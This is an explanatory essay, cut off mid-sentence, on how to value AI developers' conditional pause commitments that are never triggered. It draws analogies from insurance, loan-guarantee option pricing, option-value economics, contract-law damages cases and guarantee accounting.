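# How to credit contingent safety commitments that are never triggered

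## What are contingent safety commitments, and what would crediting them mean?

A contingent commitment is a promise to act in a stated way if a stated condition, the trigger, occurs. Loan guarantees and mutual-defence treaties have this form, as do many of the safety promises that companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made since 2023. For example, a developer might promise to stop training a model if tests suggest that it could help a novice build a biological weapon and the developer cannot reliably prevent it from doing so. If the trigger never occurs, the developer never has to do what it promised, and anyone judging its record has to decide what the promise was worth.

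Much of the AI industry now makes promises of this kind in safety frameworks, which set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025. Publishing them is still mostly voluntary, though *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

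### Where the promises came from

The first developer frameworks date from late 2023. In September, Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build more capable systems exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It took the idea from a scheme that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals, now called METR, were developing. Three months later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which it would stop developing any model whose risk still scored "critical" after safeguards.

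Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made a collective version of the promise at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The companies were to define those thresholds, with input from home governments "as appropriate", before a further summit in France in early 2025. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, objected the same day that the pledge had no legal weight and named no specific thresholds. The second objection is more serious here because the companies had promised to act before anyone had defined what would require them to.

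Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of contingent safety commitments in 2023, set out their general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2024). If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In his worked example, the capability is coaching a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, so that they have a substantial chance (he suggests above 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer may release such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can do neither, it should not keep the model.

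Karnofsky saw a political advantage in the conditional form. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support the promise because they think it will constrain developers, while people who expect them late or never can support it because they think it will require little more than running some tests. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, but it also means that two developers can make the same promise while expecting very different burdens.

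### The parts of a pause clause

A pause clause is a commitment to stop or delay developing or releasing a model if the trigger occurs. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. The cybersecurity clause is a good example to examine in detail.

Its trigger is the ability level OpenAI labels Critical. A model reaches this level if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Both descriptions use words that are open to dispute, such as "many" and "hardened".

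So it matters who judges whether the trigger has occurred. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and other evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. They also appoint the group's members and may decide without the group's participation. A safety committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group may ask outside experts for opinions, but no outsider has the power to declare that the trigger has occurred.

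The promised action is to "halt further development". The wording doesn't make clear whether this covers only the model in question or also other models that OpenAI is training at the same time, and OpenAI could have to give up far more under the broader reading.

To resume, OpenAI must have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is weaker than requiring them to be installed, although OpenAI separately requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk while such a model is being developed. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter on paper. Once the company judged a model to be close to the next level of danger, it would not resume training until it had defined the next set of protections and put them in place. Alternatively, if closer analysis showed that the tests had been too cautious, Anthropic could write new tests, update the policy and resume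 training.

An escape clause lets the promisor set a commitment aside in stated circumstances. Under OpenAI's clause, if the company can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2023 clause was narrower. The company could imagine substantially loosening its commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

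Finally, a company can revise its own commitment. OpenAI calls its framework a living document, reviews it at least once a year, and passes amendments through the same internal process as any other decision. It also states that it expects to update the framework again before any of its models reaches a Critical level. A reader in April 2025 therefore had fair warning that the clause might change before it was needed. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its own policy between September 2023 and May 2026. There are good reasons to allow revisions, since nobody knew in 2023 how to test for these capabilities and a fixed policy would have become outdated. But the company that can revise the commitment is also the one that would lose from a pause. This became a practical concern in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model.

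### Pausing, escalating and watching rivals

Many contingent commitments allow development to continue after the trigger occurs. An escalation clause, for example, commits a developer to add stronger safeguards at that point. OpenAI's High level, one step below Critical, works this way. When a model can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets from start to finish, OpenAI can continue development but must tighten its security and put protections against misuse in place before outside release.

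The two kinds of commitment overlap. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a single test result could lead to either. If the protections for the next level were ready, the company would switch them on and keep training; otherwise it would pause. Counting pauses is therefore a poor way to measure how seriously a company took its commitment, because a well-prepared developer can reach its trigger without pausing, while a badly prepared one has to pause or break its word.

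A competitor-contingent commitment has a trigger that depends on what rival developers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one that applies if the company has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

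This resembles OpenAI's escape clause in that both depend on rivals' conduct, but the burden of proof is reversed. OpenAI's 2025 promise stands until the company confirms that a rival has behaved badly, so it still binds when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Anthropic's 2026 promise takes effect only once the company has clear evidence that it is ahead, so it does not bind under the same uncertainty. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether it is ahead.

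### Value before and after the fact

Such a promise has an ex ante value, which is its value before anyone knows whether the trigger will occur, and an ex post value, which is its value once that is known. For example, a promise to pause in 2027 if a dangerous model arrives has an ex ante value in 2026, when no one knows whether the model will arrive. Someone looking back in 2028 will know whether it did, and may value the same promise quite differently.

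Judging a promise in advance calls for its expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of appearing within three years. Suppose also that the honour probability, the chance that the developer would keep its promise to pause if the model appeared, is one half. The promise then has a one in twenty chance of producing a pause, so its expected value is a twentieth of the pause's net benefit, meaning the good it would do minus the harm from the delay. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find, but they show why a promise can have some value in advance even though it will probably never be triggered.

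The honour probability depends on the commitment's detailed terms. A developer can avoid a pause without openly breaching its commitment if it judges its own compliance, has a wide escape clause, or can easily revise the terms. To someone the pause would have protected, it makes little difference whether the developer broke the promise or rewrote it a week earlier. Karnofsky himself cautioned Carnegie Endowment readers that, in the long run, one should not expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

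### Two developers with the same record

Imagine two developers, A and B, that train models of similar ability over the same three years. At the start, A publishes a pause clause, promising that if any of its models crosses a stated threshold, it will halt development until it has adequate safeguards. B makes no such promise. Three years later, neither company has paused, and as far as anyone knows, no model from either has crossed A's threshold. A list of their releases would show no difference between them, but A thinks it has earned some credit that B has not.

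"Credit" can mean three things here, and people who disagree about A may simply have different ones in mind.

One claim is that the promise was worth having because it gave the public some chance of protection during those three years, whether or not they ever needed it. This claim is about ex ante value, so it can be true even if A never did anything differently. But the promise must have made A more likely to pause than it would otherwise have been, since a developer that has promised nothing, such as B, might also stop when it sees danger.

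Another is that the promise changed what someone did. A may have hired security staff earlier than it otherwise would have, or a rival may have copied the clause. Anthropic made a claim of this sort in a statement that Karnofsky quotes, reporting that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next level. This is the company's own account of its motives, but it does at least describe something that happened. Testing such a claim requires knowing what A would have done without the promise, and B is a guide to that only if the two were alike to begin with. The promise can also change behavior for the worse, because a developer whose commitment would be burdensome if triggered has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to trigger it.

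In the remaining sense, crediting the promise means treating it as evidence about the promisor. Perhaps only a developer that takes the danger seriously would publish a clause that might stop its most valuable project. Or perhaps A's managers were sure the threshold was far out of reach and saw a chance for free publicity. The text fits both explanations, so a reader has to look at what A could have lost by making the promise and what A believed at the time.

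A promise can earn credit in one of these senses but not the others. If A was already as careful as it could be, the clause may not have changed its daily work but may still have made a pause more likely in an emergency. If A never meant to keep its word but its own engineers believed the clause, they may have built better safeguards because of it, so the promise did some good without reflecting well on A's leaders. And a clause with a threshold set far too high might come from sincere people and protect nobody. An assessor who combines these into one score for "commitments" has to decide which of the three the score measures.

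It is unclear how much credit A should get. Both companies built the same models and neither ever stopped, so it seems odd to rank one above the other for a promise it never had to act on. Yet if A gets nothing, its credit depends on whether a dangerous model happened to appear, which may have been largely outside its control, and a developer that wants recognition has little reason to make promises about unlikely disasters. It is also hard to tell whether A really never had to pause. The technology may have advanced slowly, A may have held back to stay below the threshold, or its tests may have been too weak to detect a crossing, and outsiders would see the same three years without a pause in each case.

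## What is such a promise worth in advance?

Most fire insurance policies never pay a claim, yet few owners conclude that they wasted their money. Insurers and lenders have long priced protection that will probably go unused, and much of their reasoning also applies to a pause clause. They price standby value, which is the value, judged in advance, of having protection available. This value excludes any effect the protection has on how people behave.

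### Insurance and the price of standing ready

If a $200,000 house has a 1 percent chance of burning down this year, an insurer that promises to replace it has an expected payout of $2,000, even though there is a 99 percent chance it will pay nothing.

The owner would probably pay more than $2,000 for that promise, because losing $200,000 at once would hurt her more than losing $2,000 a hundred times over a century. Economists call this risk aversion. Someone indifferent to risk would pay at most $2,000, the expected payout. Under the common assumption that each halving of her wealth would hurt her equally, the owner would pay up to about $4,000. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) ties the extra payment to how strongly the buyer dislikes risk and how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average.

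The seller of such a promise has costs even in years when nothing triggers it, because the seller must keep money available that it could have used elsewhere. This is why banks charge companies for unused credit lines.

The US Treasury sold a promise of this kind in September 2008. Money market funds hold short-term debt and try to keep every share worth exactly $1, so savers treat them much like bank accounts. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Reserve Primary Fund, a large money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, and its shares fell below $1. McNamara (2016), in *Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds*, reports that investors pulled roughly $300 billion out of similar funds within a week. On September 19 the Treasury announced that it would cover losses on existing holdings in any fund that paid a fee. The guarantee covered as much as $3 trillion,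 according to InvestmentNews' *Money market fund guarantee program to end* (2009).

The guarantee program expired a year later. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2009) reported no losses and about $1.2 billion in fees, and the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, agrees that nobody made a claim. Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, called the result "a healthy return to taxpayers."

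A year without claims was a good result, but it doesn't show that the Treasury charged enough. On $3 trillion, the fees come to about 4 cents per $100. If there was a 1 percent chance in September 2008 of a bill larger than $120 billion, the expected payout exceeded the fees and the Treasury charged the funds too little. The absence of claims can't settle whether that chance was 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The guarantee also helped stop the run, which may have been its main benefit, but standby value doesn't include changes in investors' behavior.

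### A guarantee as an option

Expected payouts are hard to estimate when the danger changes from month to month. Merton (1977) dealt with this in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* by applying option pricing theory. A put option protects its holder against a fall in an asset's value by giving them the right to sell the asset at a fixed price on or before a fixed date.

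Mody and Patro (1996), in *Valuing and Accounting for Loan Guarantees*, explain why a loan guarantee is equivalent to a put option. Suppose a firm owes F and its assets are worth V when the debt falls due. If V is greater than F, the lender is repaid and the guarantee pays nothing. If V is less than F, the guarantor in effect buys the assets for F and loses F − V. A put option on the firm's assets with a sale price of F has the same payoffs.

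A small example shows how the pricing works. A firm has assets worth $120 today and owes $100 in a year. The interest rate is zero. In a year the assets will be worth either $160 or $80, so a guarantee of the debt will pay either nothing or $20.

The guarantee is worth $10, because an investor with $10 could produce the same payoffs without it. The investor borrows a quarter of the assets, sells it for $30, and promises to buy it back in a year. With the original $10, the investor now has $40 to set aside. If the assets rise to $160, buying back the quarter costs all $40. If they fall to $80, buying it back costs $20 and leaves $20.

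If the assets rise, the guarantee expires unused. Its owner has paid $10 and received nothing, but $10 was still the right price. The price also depends on how far the assets could fall. If the possible values were $200 and $40, with the assets still worth $120 today, the guarantee would pay $60 in the bad outcome and be worth $30.

A guarantee can be worth a lot even while the borrower is still paying. Mody and Patro report Merton's estimates for ten corporate bonds in May 1990, when none was in default. An MGM/UA bond traded at $63.38 but would have been worth $118.24 without any risk of default, so a full guarantee was worth $54.86. A guarantee on a Union Carbide bond was worth $10.64. Economists still use this method, and the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

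The method has limits as a guide to pause clauses. It works because investors can buy and sell the assets, but a pandemic is not an asset they can trade, so anyone valuing a pause clause has to estimate the probabilities directly. Mäler makes a similar complaint about natural resources, many of which have no market in which people could share the risk. Also, the owner of a put option decides whether to use it, whereas under a pause clause the developer decides, and the people whom the pause would protect have no right to demand it.

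### The dispute over "option value"

Environmental economists have long argued over whether protecting a resource has value beyond the average benefit people can expect from using it. The argument began with Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964). *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) retells his example of a private owner who runs a park with a unique attraction, such as Sequoia National Park, and charges each visitor the most they will pay. If the revenue still doesn't cover the costs, the owner will close the park. Weisbrod thought this could be a mistake, because people who might visit one day would pay something to keep the park open, and what they would pay counts even if some of them never come.

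In the later debate, option value means option price minus expected surplus. Option price is the most a person would pay in advance, whatever happens afterward, to secure access. Expected surplus is the average of what access would turn out to be worth to them, minus any charge for using it. The name "option value" is misleading, because a service can be well worth paying for in advance and still have an option value of zero or less.

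Several economists doubted that option value added anything to consumer's surplus. Long, quoted by Reiling and Anderson, called it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus" and said that it should replace the older measure, not be added to it. Zeckhauser, in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, observed that visitors gain nothing from keeping the option open if the owner will later charge them everything the visit is worth to them. Lindsay defended Weisbrod by comparing the extra payment to an insurance premium, and in 1971 Cicchetti and Freeman seemed to prove that option value was always positive for risk-averse people.

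Schmalensee showed in 1972 that option value could be negative. Suppose someone will earn either $40,000 or $10,000 next year, with equal chances. They can secure access to a service for a fixed payment that is due whichever income they earn. The service would be worth $4,000 to them at the higher income and nothing at the lower one, so their expected surplus is $2,000. But they would also have to pay in the bad year, when money is tight. If their well-being rises with the square root of their income, a standard way to represent risk aversion, they will pay only about $1,300, so the option value is about −$700.

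Suppose instead that the service is worth $4,000 only in the bad year. Expected surplus is still $2,000, but they will pay about $2,600 because the service now works like insurance, helping them when they most need it.

This is also why the 1971 proof reached a different result. Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, found that a fuller version of the proof rested on two strong assumptions: that people have the same income in every possible future, and that with access secured they are equally well off in all of them. An extra dollar then matters equally in every future, which removes what can make option value negative. Anderson judged the proof correct but of limited practical use, since few real options guarantee anyone a fixed level of well-being.

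The sign of option value matters because of a shortcut that Graham-Tomasi (1985) describes in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*. If option value were always positive, any project whose expected surplus exceeded its cost would pass, without the expense of measuring option price. Bishop (1982) appeared to rescue part of the shortcut by finding that option value is positive for people who are sure they want something but unsure whether it will be available. But Graham-Tomasi and Myers (1989), in *On Supply Side Option Value*, stress that his case is narrow, because the project must make the supply certain. With a pause clause, protection remains uncertain because the developer may not keep its word. An unreliable guarantee can even make the worst outcome worse, because the buyer may pay for it and suffer the loss anyway.

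There is still a case for adding an amount for risk aversion. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty*, which restates an argument from 1981, Graham distinguished risks that people face separately from risks they face together. Whether a given family visits Yellowstone is a separate risk, while a dry year affects every farmer who relies on the same dam. He argued that when similar people share a risk and the project's cost is certain, option price is the right measure of what protection is worth to them. A dangerous AI model would be a shared risk, and Mäler notes that pooling does little to reduce the burden of risks that hit everyone at once. A catastrophe would also leave many people poorer, as in the second version of the income example.

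The textbook chapter *Option Price and Option Value* (2017) reports that economists now generally accept option price as the theoretically correct measure, but analysts almost always calculate expected benefits instead. Schmalensee recommended expected surplus as the best available approximation. For a pause clause, it is also sensible to calculate the expected value first and then argue separately about a premium for risk.

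### A formula for a pause clause

The expected value of a pause clause is a sum over the dangerous situations that might arise:

V = Σ (p × d × h × a × H) − C

Here p is the probability that the trigger occurs, such as a model becoming able to help novices build biological weapons, d is the chance that the developer detects it, and h is the honour probability. H is the harm if nobody pauses, and a is the share of it that a pause would avert. C is the cost of having the clause, including testing, preparation and the expected cost of any pauses, some of which will be false alarms.

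Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them can make the promise worth little, even if the others are high. A developer that is certain to keep its word but misses half of all triggers provides no more protection than one that catches every trigger and pauses half the time. A pause that averts only a fifth of the harm, perhaps because a rival releases a similar model a month later, is worth a fifth as much as one that averts all of it, however faithfully the developer carries it out.

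For the value of the promise alone, h should be only the amount by which the promise raises the chance of a pause. If the developer would pause 40 percent of the time without a promise and 60 percent with one, h is 20 percentage points.

Each situation needs its own row because the factors vary between situations. In the invented example below, harm is in arbitrary units, detection and the share of harm averted are both 1, and costs are zero.

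| Situation | Probability | Harm | Expected harm | Honour probability | Value of clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild danger | 4% | 500 | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Severe danger | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Both | 5% | | 70 | 50% on average | 17 |

Four out of five dangers are mild, so the developer would keep its word half the time across all the occasions on which the trigger might occur. But the promise is worth only 17 of the 70 units of total expected harm, because the severe danger accounts for 50 of those units and the developer is least likely to keep its word there. Weighted by harm, the probability that it honours the promise is only 24 percent. Multiplying the total harm by the unweighted 50 percent would give 35, more than double the true value.

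The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the developer would pause in 40 percent of mild cases and 90 percent of severe ones, the average over occasions is again 50 percent, but the clause is worth 53. Two developers could therefore have the same general reputation for keeping promises even though one developer's clause is worth three times as much as the other's.

This makes a good record hard to interpret. Mild dangers are more common, so most evidence about whether a company keeps its safety promises will come from cases where keeping them took fairly little sacrifice. If a company delayed a minor release by two weeks, that is some evidence of how it would act in the first row of the table, but very little evidence of how it would act in the second.

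### When the guarantor is weakest

In finance, wrong-way risk is the danger that a guarantor will be most likely to fail when its customer most needs it to pay. A bank takes this risk if it insures its mortgages with a company that has invested its own reserves in mortgages. The insurer will look sound as long as house prices hold up.

Simple option formulas do not account for this problem. Mody and Patro start from a guarantee that is certain to pay, then caution that the value of any real guarantee ultimately depends on the guarantor's creditworthiness. Episcopos, in *The Implied Bank Insurance Fund Under Credit Risk*, similarly criticizes option models of deposit insurance for ignoring the chance that the insurance fund itself will default. In the earlier example, a reliable guarantee of the firm's $100 debt was worth $10. Suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely, and that the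 guarantor is sure to be solvent if the firm does well but has only a 60 percent chance of being solvent if it does badly. The guarantee pays only when the firm does badly, so it is worth 60 percent of $10, or $6. Using the guarantor's average chance of solvency, 80 percent, would overvalue it at $8.

Even the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds was of uncertain worth in advance. *Treasury Ends Money Market Fund Guarantee*, a note from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, says the program initially provided up to $50 billion, less than 2 percent of the industry's $3 trillion. That would have been plenty if a few funds had failed, but if the whole industry had collapsed, investors would have had to trust the government to find more.

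Unlike a bankrupt insurer, an AI developer can nearly always do what it promised, since stopping a training run requires no reserves. But it may not be willing to. A model capable of severe harm is likely to be among the most valuable things the company has ever built, and it may arrive when rivals are close behind and investors expect a release. All of this makes the company less willing to pause in the situations where a pause would do the most good. But severe danger could also bring pressure from governments, employees and the public that a milder danger would not, which is how a developer might come to have the 90 percent figure rather than the 10 percent one. Assuming either pattern without looking at the particular company would be a mistake.

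The wording of a commitment can build in wrong-way risk, meaning that the promise is weakest when it is most needed. OpenAI's 2025 commitment has an escape clause, and Anthropic's 2026 competitor-contingent commitment requires Anthropic to have a lead. Both promises are therefore weakest when several developers have dangerous models at once, which may well be the most dangerous situation.

The companies reasonably reply that a pause by one developer achieves little if the others carry on. In the formula, a is small in those situations. Suppose that a lone pause would avert only a fifth of the severe harm in the table. Even a developer certain to keep its word would then provide 10 units of value there instead of 50, so a weak promise loses less value than it seemed to. The reply supports writing an escape clause, but it also makes the promise less valuable, and nobody should count on it for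 much protection in a close race.

Mody and Patro mention that lenders can make a doubtful guarantee more credible with an escrow account. The guarantor places money in the account, beyond its own control, before anything goes wrong, at some extra cost. The nearest equivalent for a pause clause would be for the developer to give an outside body the power to order the pause. The developer would then make the hard decision early, before it knew how much it would lose by pausing.

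### Losing the clause before it is needed

A developer may also withdraw its clause before the danger arrives. If the chance of this is 25 percent a year, the clause has a 75 percent chance of still being in force after one year, 56 percent after two and 42 percent after three. If the dangers in the table arrive at the end of the third year, the clause's value today is about 7 instead of 17. If they are equally likely to arrive at the end of any of the three years, it is about 10.

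The 25 percent is invented, and a count of revisions is a poor substitute for a real figure. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic's policy has had eight versions in under three years), but a new version can leave a clause unchanged or strengthen it. Here h should mean the chance that the developer honours a clause still in force when the trigger occurs, so that the same failure is not counted twice.

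Assuming a constant yearly rate of withdrawal is probably too generous as well. A company has little reason to withdraw a clause that doesn't yet constrain it, but more reason as test results approach the threshold. If withdrawals cluster at that point, a clause's survival through two years in which it was unlikely to be triggered is weak evidence that it will survive a third in which the company might have to act on it. OpenAI's stated plan to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level fits this pattern.

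A notice period would make a company's clause worth more from the day of publication, even if no dangerous model ever appeared. If the company could weaken the clause only after a year's public warning, the old terms would still bind it during the months when it had most to gain from changing them.

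## Does the promise lose its worth once the danger has passed?

Suppose a developer keeps a pause clause in force for three years and none of its models comes near the threshold. At the start, the clause has a positive expected value under the formula. By the end, everyone knows the trigger did not occur, so p is zero and only the cost C remains. Both calculations are correct, but they seem to conflict on whether the promise was worth anything.

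Courts and accountants have dealt with this question for centuries, because people often pay for protection, never use it, and then argue about the money. Their answer depends on what the dispute is about.

### Keeping the premium

In August 1776 an insurer covered the ship Isabella for twelve months at £9 per £100 insured. The policy excluded capture by the Americans, who were then fighting Britain. About two months later an American privateer captured her. The insurer owed nothing for the loss, and there was no ship to insure for the remaining ten months, so the policyholder asked for part of the premium back.

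Lord Mansfield held in *Tyrie v Fletcher* (1777) that an insurer must return the premium if it never runs the risk, for instance because the ship never leaves port. Once the risk has begun, even for a single day, the insurer keeps the whole sum. It earns the premium by being exposed to a loss, so a safe voyage is no reason for a refund.

This reasoning doesn't require an insurer to keep all twelve months' premium after two months of cover. Mansfield allowed that because the parties had agreed on one price for one undivided risk, and many modern policies refund the unexpired months when a customer cancels. Under either rule, customers get no refund for the months that passed safely.

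Under Britain's Marine Insurance Act 1906, owners without news of a ship at sea can insure it "lost or not lost," which covers the ship even if it has already sunk. If the ship had already arrived safely when the parties made the contract, the insurer keeps the premium unless it knew of the arrival. Protection can therefore count as given even when the danger was over before the contract began.

Instead of a premium, an AI developer that adopts a pause clause may get favorable press, easier recruitment or more patience from regulators. By Mansfield's reasoning, it can keep these benefits after three years in which nothing triggers the clause, provided that it really might have had to pause. If the clause covers automated cyberattacks and all the company's models are far too weak to carry out such an attack, there is very little chance of a pause.

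### Promises that bind nobody

A promise can also be empty from the start. American contract law normally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in exchange, called consideration. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* reproduces the rule from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, that the promisor must have sought the other side's act or promise in exchange for its own. Williston argues in *Final Definition Of Valid Consideration In Bilateral Contracts* that even a promise that may never require anything can be consideration, because its condition might occur and a chance of having to perform is enough.

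Under section 76 of the Restatement, a conditional promise does not count as consideration if the promisor knows, when making it, that the condition cannot occur. An insurer that knows a ship has docked gives nothing by promising to pay if the ship sank on the way.

Section 77 covers promises that leave the promisor a free choice. A merchant who promises to deliver coal or do nothing, whichever he prefers, has promised nothing. A promise with alternatives counts as consideration if each alternative would have counted by itself, or if there is a substantial possibility that events will remove the empty alternative before the promisor chooses.

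Most pause clauses would pass the first test, since a developer that thinks a threshold is five years away doesn't know that its models cannot reach it. The second is harder to pass, because developers can revise their own policies. American courts have faced a similar problem with employers that require staff to settle disputes by private arbitration, promise to do the same, and reserve a right to change the scheme. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court upheld such a promise because the company had to give ten days' notice of changes and could not apply them to disputes it already knew about. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), a federal appeals court found a similar promise illusory because the employer could change the terms retroactively. A pause clause that the developer can rewrite on the day a model crosses the threshold is closer to the promise in *Carey*.

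It matters less that the developer judges for itself whether the trigger has occurred. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a buyer of land could withdraw if the leases he found for it did not satisfy him. The California Supreme Court held that he had still made a real promise, because he had to judge the leases honestly. By the same logic, OpenAI's promise isn't empty merely because its chief executive has the final say. But a court could enforce the buyer's duty of honesty, while a voluntary safety framework generally gives the public no contract to sue on.

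### What the breach cost

Hindsight matters much more when someone breaks a promise and the other side seeks damages. English courts try to put the victim in the position they would have been in if the promise had been kept, and that position can depend on what happened after the breach.

The leading case is the House of Lords' *Golden Strait Corp. v. Nippon Yusen Kubishka Kaisha* (2007), usually called *The Golden Victory* after the ship. In July 1998 the ship's owners chartered her to a Japanese shipping company until at least December 2005. Either side could cancel if war broke out between certain countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Iraq. In December 2001, with almost four years left, the charterers wrongfully handed the ship back, and the owners claimed damages. In March 2003, before the arbitrator had set the amount, the second Gulf War began. The arbitrator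 found that the charterers would have used the war to cancel, lawfully and at no cost. The owners had therefore lost either four years of the charter or only about fifteen months.

Three of the five judges chose fifteen months. New Law Journal's *Golden Strait Corporation v Nippon Yusen Kubishika Kaisha* (2008) reports Lord Carswell's reasoning. If war had not broken out by the time of the arbitration, the arbitrator would have had to estimate its likelihood and reduce the damages accordingly. Since war had broken out, the arbitrator did not need to make that estimate.

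Lords Bingham and Walker dissented. Bingham argued that the owners lost a charter with nearly four years to run on the day of the breach, when war was too unlikely to affect the charter's market value. If the charterers had paid promptly, they would have paid on that basis. He also thought that businesses need legal certainty, a concern that *The Golden Victory and Beyond* (Smith, 2017) traces through the later cases. *Case Comment* (Hayes, 2015) adds that the owners had no control over the event that reduced their claim, and that they could have won much more if the case had been heard before the war.

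Suppose, for illustration, that the charter had four years left and brought the owners $1 million a year more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose also that, on the day of the breach, there was a 10 percent chance that war would end the charter after fifteen months. Ignoring interest, the charter was worth about $3.7 million that day. In hindsight, the lost performance was worth $1.25 million if the war came and $4 million if it didn't, so using hindsight can raise an award as well as lower it.

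In 2015 the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a single sale. Bunge had agreed to sell Nidera 25,000 tonnes of Russian wheat for shipment in late August 2010. On August 5 Russia announced a ban on wheat exports, to start on August 15. Bunge cancelled on August 9, too early because Russia might still have lifted the ban in time. Nidera treated this as a breach and claimed $3,062,500, the difference between the contract price and the market price. But the ban stayed in place, so Bunge could have cancelled lawfully if it had waited. The court therefore awarded Nidera $5 (UK Supreme Court press summary, *Bunge SA (Appellant) v Nidera BV*, 2015).

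Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, thought that the majority in *The Golden Victory* had valued the service the parties would actually have performed, while the dissenters had valued the charter itself, at its market price on the day it ended. He agreed with the majority. Goldberg (2024), in *After the Golden Victory*, thinks both decisions were mistaken. He treats a contract as an asset and argues that compensation should equal its fall in value at the moment of breach, when the price already reflects the chance of a war or of an end to the embargo. This is an ex ante value, measured on the day of the breach instead of the day of the promise.

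The courts have not followed him. In August 2026, Hill Dickinson's *Common law compensatory damages -v- contractual default clauses* found that the Bunge principle was largely unchanged. Weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had repeated that a contract needs clear words to give compensation where there was no loss.

The main rule has one qualification that matters for guarantees. In a 2014 case that Smith discusses, the insurance company Ageas had bought a business whose accounts overstated its revenue by understating bad debts. After the sale, bad debts fell well below the forecasts, and AIG, which had insured Ageas against false accounts, argued that the loss was therefore smaller. The judge disagreed because Ageas had taken on the risk that the business would do better or worse than expected, and so was entitled to keep the benefit when it did better. A buyer of protection similarly accepts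 the chance of not needing it, so a safe outcome is no reason to reopen the bargain. The Supreme Court did not consider this qualification in Bunge, so it is less certain than the main rule.

### Standing ready and paying

Under ASC 460, the section of the American accounting code on guarantees, a guarantor has a definite duty to stand ready throughout the term and a separate duty to pay if the guarantee is triggered. For most guarantees, it must record a liability for standing ready on the day it issues the guarantee, even if it expects never to pay. Before this rule was introduced in 2002, guarantors commonly recorded nothing until a payment looked probable.

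The guarantee of a firm's $100 debt in the earlier example was worth $10. A guarantor that receives $10 for it records $10 in cash and a $10 liability for standing ready to pay. As the year passes without a default, the guarantor can gradually move the $10 from liabilities to income. It doesn't go back at the end and record that the guarantee was worthless all along. The guarantor accounts separately for the payments it may have to make if the firm defaults. Since a 2016 reform of the rules on credit losses, guarantors of loans have generally had to estimate those payments from the first day too.

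One view treats protection as a service that the guarantor delivers over time, as a night watchman does. The watchman's employer owes him for a night when nothing happens, and by morning that night's protection is used up.

### What Bank of America paid for

In 2009 Bank of America paid for a government guarantee that it never used and, formally, never had. It had just taken over Merrill Lynch, an investment bank with large potential losses. On January 15 it agreed on a term sheet with the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, under which the government would share losses on a pool of about $118 billion in assets. In return, the bank would give the government $4 billion of preferred stock with an 8 percent dividend, plus warrants, which are rights to buy shares (US Department of the Treasury, 2009). The Federal Reserve would also charge 0.2 percent a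 year on money it stood ready to lend but had not lent.

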